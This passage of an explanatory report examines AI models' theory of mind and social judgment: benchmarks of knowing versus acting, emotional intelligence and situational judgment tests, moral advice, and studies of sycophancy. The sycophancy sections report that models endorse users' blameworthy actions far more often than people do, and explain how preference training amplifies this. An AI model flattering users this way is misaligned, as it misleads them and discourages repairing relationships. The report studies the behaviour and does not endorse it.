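| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Among the four stronger models, the ranking for answering questions is the exact reverse of the ranking for acting. GPT-5 scored lowest on the questions and by far the highest in action, with no reliable difference between its two scores. Its answers also did little to predict which tasks it could do. It achieved the goal in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of those it had answered incorrectly.

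The comparison with people is less exact because the human participants used a mouse in a visual version of the task, and Slater and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks. Slater and colleagues also conclude that people performed more consistently than GPT-5 across the five settings. GPT-5's success rates had a standard deviation of about five percentage points between settings, compared with one point for people. But with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about four points, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

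The characters in these tasks go where the model sends them and have no plans of their own, so they are much easier to manage than real people. An assistant that can arrange what people see could inform or mislead them. All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, although the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

### Working with a partner

*EnactToM* is a set of 300 tasks in simulated 3D homes, where two or three agents usually have to cooperate. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only another can reach that cabinet. After each attempt, the agents also answer questions about what their partners know.

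Juneja, Lu and their co-authors first ran every task with all private information revealed to everyone, to check that a failure wasn't just a problem with finding rooms or handling objects. They discarded the tasks that agents still failed. An automatic generator wrote the tasks from examples that earlier models had passed or failed. Failed examples made up 80% of the mixture for standard tasks and 90% for hard ones.

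The abstract contrasts a success rate of 0.0% on the hard tasks with 45.0% on the questions about them. But the 0.0% counts only tasks that a model completed in all three of its attempts, while the 45.0% is an average over single attempts. The next table uses single attempts throughout.

| | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
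| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of all seven models | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the hard tasks, the gap between acting and answering is large even with this fairer comparison. On the standard tasks there is no gap on average, and both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. The process that produced the hard tasks favoured situations where models had failed to act successfully, but it did not make the questions harder, and scores on the questions more than doubled. The hard tasks therefore show that models can describe what a partner knows and still fail to cooperate, but they are a poor measure of how often this happens.

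The individual failures are easier to interpret. The research team examined 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent had information a partner needed but shared it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its own part, such as opening a fridge, but didn't make sure that the teammate who needed to know found out. Other agents wasted their few messages on the wrong partner or repeatedly asked a partner to go into a room the partner couldn't enter.

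### Conversations with people

If theory of mind benchmarks measure something useful in conversation, raising a model's scores should make it better to talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used four published techniques that raise these scores. Two add instructions to the prompt, such as to take the other person's perspective, and two train the model further. They then compared the original and modified models on nine tasks.

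The techniques did not reliably improve performance on tasks with a definite goal, such as helping a simulated user with mathematics, code or a document. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on one set of problems rose from 83.2% to 83.4% with the most successful technique. Llama's accuracy in physics fell by 6.6 percentage points after one kind of training.

In simulated counselling, either prompting technique raised GPT-4o's average rating slightly, from 7.37 to 7.58, with most of the improvement in listening and empathy. Both kinds of further training lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40 points.

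One hundred real users each chose a personal topic, such as academic pressure, and ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its variants over three rounds of conversation. They put the original GPT-4o first 21.9% of the time and its most popular variant first 29.1% of the time, but the overall rankings did not differ reliably for either model.

This study shows that a model can score higher on a benchmark without leaving its users better off. It can't show that theory of mind is useless in conversation, because the gains may have been too small for people to notice, or GPT-4o may already have understood its users well enough for these tasks. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards.

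### Reading a theory of mind score

Suppose the clinic that uses a model to sort messages also wants it to write replies. A patient writes that she will see the doctor on Thursday. The clinic has moved her appointment to Tuesday, but she hasn't opened the letter about it. A model with a high score on false-belief questions will probably answer correctly if asked which day she has in mind. The score is much weaker evidence that the model will mention Tuesday in its reply, or that it won't record her as careless if she misses the appointment.

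The clinic can find out by giving the model a set of such messages and checking the replies. It should do this before choosing a model, because among the four stronger models in Slater and colleagues' experiment, the one with the highest question score was the worst at acting. If the replies are poor, the clinic could try a simple fix based on Gu and colleagues' reminder, having the model first write down what the patient knows and then include that note when it drafts the reply. The clinic would have to test this too, because the reminder corrected most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments but left Llama 3.1 405B wrong roughly three-quarters of the time.

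## Why do AI abilities arrive in a different order from a child's?

A ten-year-old who can do long division can usually subtract too, because children's abilities develop in a regular order. AI models learn from different material and for different purposes, and their abilities arrive in a different order, so a model that passes a hard test may fail an easier one. People often assume it will pass both, as they reasonably would with a child. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the different order, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

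The comparison with children has shaped forecasts too. In a well-known chart, the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner labelled GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extended the line to an automated AI researcher. The policy researcher Helen Toner criticises this picture in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. Toner thought her three-year-old could probably do the line task within a year.

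### When a harder test vouches for an easier one

In 2004, the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu arranged five theory of mind tasks in the order preschoolers usually begin to pass them.

| Task | What the child has to understand | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | People can want different things | You like biscuits and this man likes carrots. Which will he choose? |
| Diverse beliefs | People can think different things | You think the cat is in the bushes and this girl thinks it is in the garage. Where will she look? |
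| Knowledge access | Someone who hasn't looked may not know | You have seen what is in the drawer. Does Polly, who hasn't, know what is there? |
| False belief | Someone can be wrong | This plaster box has a toy pig in it. What will a boy who hasn't opened it think is inside? |
| Hidden emotion | Someone can feel one way and look another | A boy is sad but doesn't want his friends to know. How does he feel, and how will he try to look? |

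On a perfect scale of this kind, a child who passes one task also passes every task before it. Five tasks allow 32 patterns of passes and failures, but only six fit the scale: no passes, the first task only, the first two, and so on up to all five. A child with a 50% chance of passing each task would produce one of those six patterns only 19% of the time. Most children's results fit, and psychologists have found a similar order in many countries and among children with impaired hearing. A child who understands hidden emotions therefore almost certainly understands that people want different things.

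Experience can slightly change the order in which children pass these tasks. Children in China and Iran usually pass the knowledge task before the diverse beliefs task, perhaps because the adults around them talk more about what people know than about differences of opinion. AI systems don't grow up as children do, so their order could plausibly differ far more.

Passing a harder test would show that a model has an easier skill if nobody could pass the test without that skill, just as nobody can do long division without subtracting. Written tests rarely guarantee this. For example, a model may recognise a hidden emotion without a general grasp of desires, because stories often describe people who laugh along while feeling hurt.

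The inference would also be reasonable if researchers had tested many models and found that those that passed the harder test nearly always passed the easier one. The order of difficulty for models might be regular but different from the order for children. In CogToM, one small model did best on the tasks that children master last. If that pattern held across models, passing the desire task would be good evidence that a model could recognise hidden emotions, but recognising hidden emotions would be weak evidence that it could pass the desire task. Even then, a new training method could change the order.

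Software offers one example of this kind of check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how well human completion time predicts difficulty for AI. It predicts difficulty well over most of the range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model that can do a half-hour task is therefore not necessarily much better at three-minute ones, even in a field where the human order mostly holds.

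Tests designed for people also rely on assumptions about who is taking them. As The Yale Review points out, the designers of a bar exam could assume that no candidate had memorised large parts of the internet. A lawyer who passes has probably also learned to deal with clients because of how people become lawyers, but the exam does not test that skill.

### Learning about minds from text

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. The Yale Review's example is a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Training makes words such as "expected" or "deserved" more probable and words such as "grapes" less so. Predicting this sentence well requires some information about what students expect. Novels, letters and advice columns contain much more information about what people want, fear and hide from one another.

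Infants learn about people mostly by watching and interacting with them. A baby sees a hand reach for a toy without being told why, and can reach out, cry or smile and see what other people do next. This gives babies plenty of practice at linking movements to goals before they know any words for emotions. A model's training text contains many descriptions of emotions, but writers have little reason to record what is obvious to anyone in the room, such as which objects a person on the other side of a table can see.

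This explanation fits how the models perform. They do well on written questions about emotions and badly on perceptual perspective-taking, and their scores fall sharply when they have to use the picture in an illustrated story. But none of those tests varied the training material, so they can't show that text caused the pattern.

Researchers disagree about how much AI can learn from text. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network that learns to predict words well also learns about people's hopes and motivations. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Current frontier models also learn from images, so their performance is no longer a direct test of that claim. Some of them now match adults on a simple version of Woodward's task, which suggests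 that a weakness at interpreting actions need not be permanent.

If text is an important cause, models should judge people best when someone has put the relevant facts into words, and worst when the evidence is a glance or a pause. They should get better at interpreting glances and pauses as they learn from more video and interaction. They should probably also have more information to draw on when judging the kinds of people who often write about themselves, though nobody in this debate has measured this.

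### Common wordings and likely answers

Learning to predict words also biases models towards answers that are common in text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this bias from the training objective and confirmed it in several language models. One of its tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, so a model that only followed those steps would decode an improbable sentence as accurately as an ordinary one.

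The same team later tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable, but only 47% when it was highly improbable. It also tended to produce more reasoning text for improbable answers on all four tasks in that comparison.

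Reasoning made the model much less sensitive to a task's familiarity than earlier models had been, but did not remove the effect. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. However, the first tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, the model was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. With less probable messages, it was also better at the common cipher, which shifts letters by 13 places, than at a rare one that shifts them by 12.

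Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. The size of the effect matters more than its existence, because a person decoding by hand would also find an ordinary sentence easier. The first few words would help them guess the rest.

Small changes to the wording of a problem have caused similar mistakes. In one problem from a study by Apple researchers, described in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models in the study did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details. Almost every number in a school exercise is needed for the answer, so a model that has learned from many of these exercises may subtract the five.

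A story's usual ending can mislead a model about people too. When Shapira and colleagues made the containers in a familiar false-belief story transparent, GPT-4 wrongly gave the usual ending every time.

If this is the cause, a model should judge social situations well when people react as they usually do in writing, and make more mistakes when they don't. Suppose a patient writes to the clinic that her father has died and that she feels relieved. A model may interpret her relief as denial because grief is the more usual reaction, although she may be glad that a long illness is over. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that don't rely on probability, such as one that runs computer code. That would work for a cipher, but nobody can write a short program that works out what the patient feels.

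### Skills that a computer can check

After learning to predict text, models usually go through further training with *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The method works especially well with a *verifiable reward*, a training signal that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Computers can run millions of these checks, and Toner attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and coding to them.

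The answers to some questions about minds are just as easy to check. A false-belief story has an answer key, and a game of rock, paper, scissors has a score. But no program can check whether Anna's brother owes her an apology for moving her keys, and sensible people may disagree about it. If he apologises and they get on better afterwards, nobody knows whether they would have made up anyway. Toner gives two other examples of tasks that are hard to score: business strategy, because its results take years to appear, and planning a child's summer camps, even though it takes no great intellect.

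For tasks without an answer key, developers often use human ratings. People compare several replies and choose the best one, and the model learns to produce replies of that kind. This rewards whatever raters like, which is one way a model can become sycophantic.

If this cause is important, models should improve quickly at social questions with definite answers and more slowly at deciding how to treat someone. The results so far are mixed. Extended thinking, which relies on this kind of training, helped models considerably with long chains of beliefs, so some of the benefit carries over. But GPT-5 was worse than the older o1-preview at predicting what people would do in SimpleToM's stories, even though it was better at identifying what they knew.

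How much carries over is the crux. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a simple formula for it. Suppose a model has a main training objective, such as predicting text, and a second objective with a small weight ε. In one step of training, the improvement in a skill C is at most roughly

ΔC ≤ η × (δ + ε × M)

where η is the step size, δ is how much the main objective improves the skill, and M is how much the second objective would improve it at full weight. If δ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and M = 1, the limit is 0.06η. If the main objective happens to help more, so that δ = 0.5, the limit rises to 0.55η without any change in the second objective. A neglected skill can therefore improve quickly if it shares enough with the skills that developers are training. Shu and Wei also allow for the opposite case, in which improving one skill makes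 another worse.

Their larger claim, that uneven training effort produces uneven abilities, is close to true by definition. They measure the effort a skill receives by its share of the immediate change in all skills, so a skill that receives little effort is one that is changing little. Their measure of jaggedness also differs from the index of Morris and colleagues because it is the variance of the *gains*. A model that made all its progress on its worst skill would therefore count as very jagged, although its skills had become more even.

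The theory makes testable predictions. Making a model larger while keeping its objective narrow should preserve some unevenness, and adding an objective for a neglected skill should revive that skill. Shu and Wei present no experiments, and the size of δ for social judgment is unknown.

### Context that nobody wrote down

A model can use only the information it has. Toner asks whether someone can put the relevant information into the *context window*, the text and other material a model can use at once. This is often easy for a programming task, because the existing code is already text.

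Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals and follow guidance spread across documents, some of them out of date. When something doesn't work, she needs to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to call or write, and people have to be willing to help her. Toner doubts that anyone could paste all of this into a model, or that a system built to handle it at Georgetown would work anywhere else.

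Judgments about people depend heavily on such knowledge. A receptionist at the clinic may know that one patient jokes when he is frightened and that another writes "urgent" on everything. A new receptionist wouldn't know either fact, and neither would a model. Unlike the other causes, this one can make a model answer poorly even when it has the necessary skill. Children rarely have this problem because they first learn to understand a few people they see every day.

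The explanation is easy to test in a particular case by writing down the missing facts and asking again. If the answer is still wrong, missing context was not the only problem. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, still misjudged most of SimpleToM's characters after being reminded of what those characters knew.

People may also leave out facts on purpose. Toner lists hostility in a setting as a separate source of unevenness, because a scientist using AI for research has no reason to mislead it, while a customer or a hacker might. Someone who wants a refund or a job has reasons to shape what the model sees, so a model that understands honest messages well could do much worse when its judgment affects the person it is judging.

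Missing context may also help explain why models do worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared estimates of task length derived from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison can't separate missing context from other differences, such as how the companies chose and scored the tasks. It also concerns research work, so it is only an analogy for judging people.

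### Learning only what a task needs

Expecting a learner that passes a harder test to pass easier ones assumes that it masters simple skills fully before building complex ones on them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) tests that assumption in a game simple enough that every correct answer is known. In each round, a neural network sees a board with four weights, each placed in one of five slots, and predicts whether the next board will be low, neutral or high.

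The odds depend on the total weight in slot 1 and on a hidden switch. A high total turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a total in between leaves it unchanged. To predict perfectly, a network has to classify the total in slot 1 and track whether earlier boards left the switch on or off. It doesn't need the totals in the other four slots.

Tsiokos trained small networks on the predictions alone, then used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to try to read a slot's total from a network's internal state. The table shows how often the probe was correct.

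| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, which the task needs | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| Slots 2 to 5, which it doesn't need | 24–37% | 5–10% |
| All five slots, in a different task that needs them all | 20–37% | 88–95% |

After training, the totals that the task didn't need were harder to read than before. This doesn't prove that the information was gone, because a more flexible probe could still read those totals about 38% of the time, down from about 60%. The last row suggests that the task's demands caused the difference, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

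The networks' average error was tiny, but they made serious mistakes on certain sequences built to test memory. The correct odds for low, neutral and high are 50%, 25% and 25% with the switch off, and 25%, 25% and 50% with it on. On those sequences, the networks put about 25 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes, which is as large an error as giving the odds for the wrong switch position.

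Some networks also learned to report the five totals, and they showed a small-scale version of the gap between knowing and acting. On 326 to 770 of the 24,435 possible boards, depending on the training run, a network's report put slot 1 in the right category, but its prediction was made as if the board belonged to another. When Tsiokos fed the reported totals into the part of the network that makes the prediction, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The reminders in SimpleToM worked in a similar way.

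Further training could also badly damage a simpler skill. Tsiokos started with three networks that computed the totals correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot, then trained them on the predictions. After one update with a standard method, the networks computed the totals correctly for only 393, 5 and 518 sequences.

These results come from toy networks with about 40,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, and Tsiokos used only three training runs per condition. A language model also learns from text about almost everything, so few facts are as useless to it as the four spare totals were to these networks. Nobody has yet shown the same result in a large model, but if it carries over, a model trained to continue conversations would track who can see what only as far as that helped it continue them. It could then give good advice about a quarrel without a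 reliable version of what a three-year-old understands about seeing and knowing.

### Will the unevenness last?

Toner expects AI to keep improving and to remain bad at some important things for a long time. AI could still eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter along the way. For example, a model may be able to build a relationship with one person through text years before it can manage a video call full of people with conflicting aims.

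In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) likewise expect rapid progress but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. They cite their own test of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

The opposing view is that general progress will fill the gaps. Toner describes one version, in which AI that can do AI research can work on whatever AI is still bad at. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an investigation by METR that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

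METR's evaluation of public models supports parts of both views. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the idea that progress stops where answers can't be checked automatically. But they are still weak at some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

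A model can improve on open-ended tasks while the gap between those and checkable tasks grows. If its success rate rises from 60% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 40% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 40 points to 50. The gap may later shrink only because scores on checkable tasks can't go above 100%. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to track both kinds of task for several years, using tests hard enough that scores stay well below 100%, and compare the models with the same group of people throughout.

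Some of the proposed causes are also likely to last longer than others. More training on video should help if models rely too much on text, and reasoning has already made models less likely to default to familiar answers. Missing context may become less of a problem as models learn to ask questions and keep notes. The lack of a verifiable reward is harder to overcome, even for automated researchers. They can run experiments much faster than people, but to improve a model's judgment about apologies, they first need a reliable way to tell which judgments are good.

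## How good is AI judgment in real social situations?

Language models released in 2024 scored higher than the average person on tests of emotional intelligence, and readers rated one model's moral advice slightly above a professional ethicist's. Both comparisons used short written cases, and the emotional intelligence tests had approved answers. When people describe something they did and ask whether they behaved well, models side with them much more often than other people do. Models' moral advice can also reverse when someone rewords the question.

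### Tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence with tests that briefly describe emotional situations and offer a choice of answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies, many of whom were students.

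| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | The emotion that fits a situation, or the event that fits an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions that fit a longer description | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | The two thoughts they would have when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
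| GECo Management | What they would do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key follows a theory about which circumstances produce which emotions. In a GECo Management question, a tearful colleague says he has lost his job, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes. The options range from putting him off until another day to cancelling the meeting and taking him for coffee. This test's key follows a theory of conflict management, while experts chose the correct answers for the STEM. A high score therefore means a model usually agrees with psychologists about what people feel and what helps them.

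The models' lead was largest, at 30 percentage points, on the two GECo tests, which ask people what they would think or do themselves. Someone who knows that brooding over a boss's criticism is unhelpful may still admit to brooding and lose marks. Random answers would score 50% on GECo Regulation, so the human average of 56% probably reflects people's habits as well as their knowledge. Schlegel and colleagues see the models' consistency as an advantage, because people who are tired or angry often fail to do what they know is best.

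The size of the models' lead also depends on which people they are compared with. In a later part of the same research, 467 adults from the UK and the US averaged 62% on the tests, which would reduce the lead from 25 points to about 19. The comparison is rough because these adults took shortened versions of the STEM and STEU.

Those adults also took new versions of the tests, for which ChatGPT-4 had written both the questions and the answer keys. The new versions were about as hard as the originals on average, but some were much easier or harder. People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM and 69% on the original, but 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. A low score could mean that the questions were difficult or that ChatGPT-4's key was wrong. ChatGPT-4 clearly had a good deal of knowledge about emotions, but psychologists would still have to try out its questions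 before using them.

Schlegel and colleagues caution that emotional situations in real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete. A person in the middle of a quarrel has to work out which facts matter and think of something to say, whereas a test question provides the important facts and includes a good answer among the options.

### Difficult situations at work

Employers use *situational judgment tests* to find out how applicants would handle problems with colleagues. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave one of these tests to five chatbots and 276 people applying to train as pilots (*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, 2024). For each of twelve situations, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions. Scores range from −24 to +24. The answer key, which was not publicly available, came from 109 experts who had rated how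 effective each action would be.

The applicants averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 3.27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten attempts, about 1.6 standard deviations higher. Microsoft Copilot (17.5) and you.com's assistant (16.8) also did reliably better than the applicants, while ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) did about as well as them. The applicants were a demanding comparison group because they were well educated and had a strong reason to do their best.

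The chatbots sometimes changed their answers between attempts. Gemini and you.com's assistant each rated an action best in one attempt and worst in another. Mittelstädt and colleagues conclude that a user would have to ask several times to get reliable advice.

Asking a chatbot again would not catch every mistake. In one situation, 59% of the applicants identified the best action, but none of the chatbots did so in any of their ten attempts. Asking a second chatbot may not help much either, because chatbots that learn from similar text may make the same mistakes. When the chatbots rated every action from 1 to 10, their ratings correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.98 and with the experts' at 0.78 to 0.87.

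### Moral advice

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so researchers have asked people to rate AI models' advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no reliable difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the research, people also preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments to those of ordinary Americans.

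The preprint made a stronger claim than the published abstract. Scientific American quotes the preprint's conclusion that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", while the published title refers only to *perceived* expertise. "Perceived" better describes what the ratings measure, because readers may prefer advice that is clear, warm and confident even when it is no wiser.

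In a similar earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who had written each one. GPT-4's evaluations were rated higher than people's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style. The experiment used only ten pairs of answers, and university undergraduates wrote the human ones. A newspaper columnist is a much stronger comparison, but raters in the columnist experiment could still have been responding to style.

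The raters also had no stake in the dilemmas. Appiah and GPT-4o both worked from a finished letter, and nobody found out what happened to the letter writers. A mediator in a live dispute can ask questions, hear the other side and change course if the first suggestion goes badly. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that most researchers test whether models match human judgments on carefully selected cases. Such tests show whether a model gives the accepted verdict once someone has picked out the relevant facts.

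### How training on approval rewards flattery

*Social sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm users' conduct and self-image even when that is unwarranted. Suppose Anna's brother tells a chatbot that he moved her keys to keep them safe, and that she missed her train looking for them and is now angry with him. A sycophantic reply would assure him that he meant well and that Anna is overreacting. A reply can also flatter him by disagreeing with him, for example by saying "You did what was right for you" when he writes that he thinks he did something wrong.

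Training on human ratings can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers use raters' choices between replies to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each reply a score r. In the standard method, the scores are fitted so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chatbot then learns to write replies with high scores, while a penalty of strength λ keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. An idealised version of this training multiplies the odds of the chatbot writing A instead of B by exp((r_A − r_B) / λ).

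Suppose people prefer the flattering reply to Anna's brother only 55% of the time. The difference in scores is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. If λ is 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to write either reply before training, the odds of flattery rise to about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, whether or not the brother was in the right.

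Anthropic's researchers have linked sycophancy to this kind of training, concluding that it is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Other causes are possible, such as the supportive tone of much of the advice people post online.

### How often models take the user's side

In the largest study of the problem, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested eleven models on three collections of text. The first contained requests for personal advice, with replies from columnists or Reddit users. The second contained posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose authors the forum had found at fault. The third contained statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, such as falsely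 claiming that documents had been sent earlier and returned by the post office.

For each collection, Cheng and colleagues calculated an *action endorsement rate*:

endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly do not)

| Text | Number | People's rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
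| Reddit posts whose authors were found at fault | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful or irresponsible actions | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

The 87% is an interpretation that adds 48 percentage points to people's rate of 39%. Cheng and colleagues write that the models' rate was 48% higher than people's, but they label the models' results by their difference from 39%, which suggests percentage points. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at about 58%. The paper's main finding, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, also looks like a difference in percentage points because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47.

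The formula excludes replies that took no explicit position, which were most of the replies to the advice requests and the harmful statements. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions counted, and explicit endorsements made up roughly 10% of all 6,560. Some of the excluded replies may have encouraged the user indirectly, for example by explaining how to carry out a plan without questioning it. Cheng and colleagues tried several other ways of counting, and models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

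In the Reddit test, the models had to answer with only the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The forum had judged every poster in this collection to be at fault, so a model that answered at random would have cleared about half of them, close to the 51% that the models cleared. The result shows that models often miss wrongdoing that other people see, but not whether the cause is sycophancy or poor judgment. To find out, researchers would also have to know how often the same models blame posters whom the forum cleared. The advice requests are better evidence of sycophancy because they were not selected for a single verdict.

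The forum's users also had only the poster's account and still found fault, so hearing one side of the story does not explain the Reddit result. Human readers may notice what the poster has left out or imagine the other person's version. The models in this study apparently did so less often or gave it less weight.

The eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for models from late 2026. Deployers can repeat the method on any new model, which makes it more useful to them than the percentages.

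### What flattery does to the person who asked

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the poster at fault but GPT-4o had not. They then read either an approving or a disapproving reply to what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

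Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
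| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. People were about 10% less willing to make amends after approval, which implies averages of roughly 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after disapproval, so even those whose chatbot took their side were somewhat inclined to make amends. The difference was larger in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute: 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

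A friendlier tone made no reliable difference to these two ratings, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply. When participants thought an AI had written it, they trusted it less but were influenced just as much. An "AI-generated" label may therefore do little to protect users from flattery.

Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This suggests one way flattery might discourage apologies, although the researchers did not test it separately. It also suggests that a chatbot could do some good without giving a verdict, for example by asking Anna's brother what Anna would say happened.

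The experiments' main weakness is that they lacked a neutral condition. The approving chatbot endorsed actions about as often as leading commercial models do, but the other had instructions to treat everything the participant had done as morally unacceptable. Few people would get such a reply from an ordinary chatbot or a friend. Harsh replies could therefore have caused some of the difference by making people feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues mention the missing condition as a limitation and say that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

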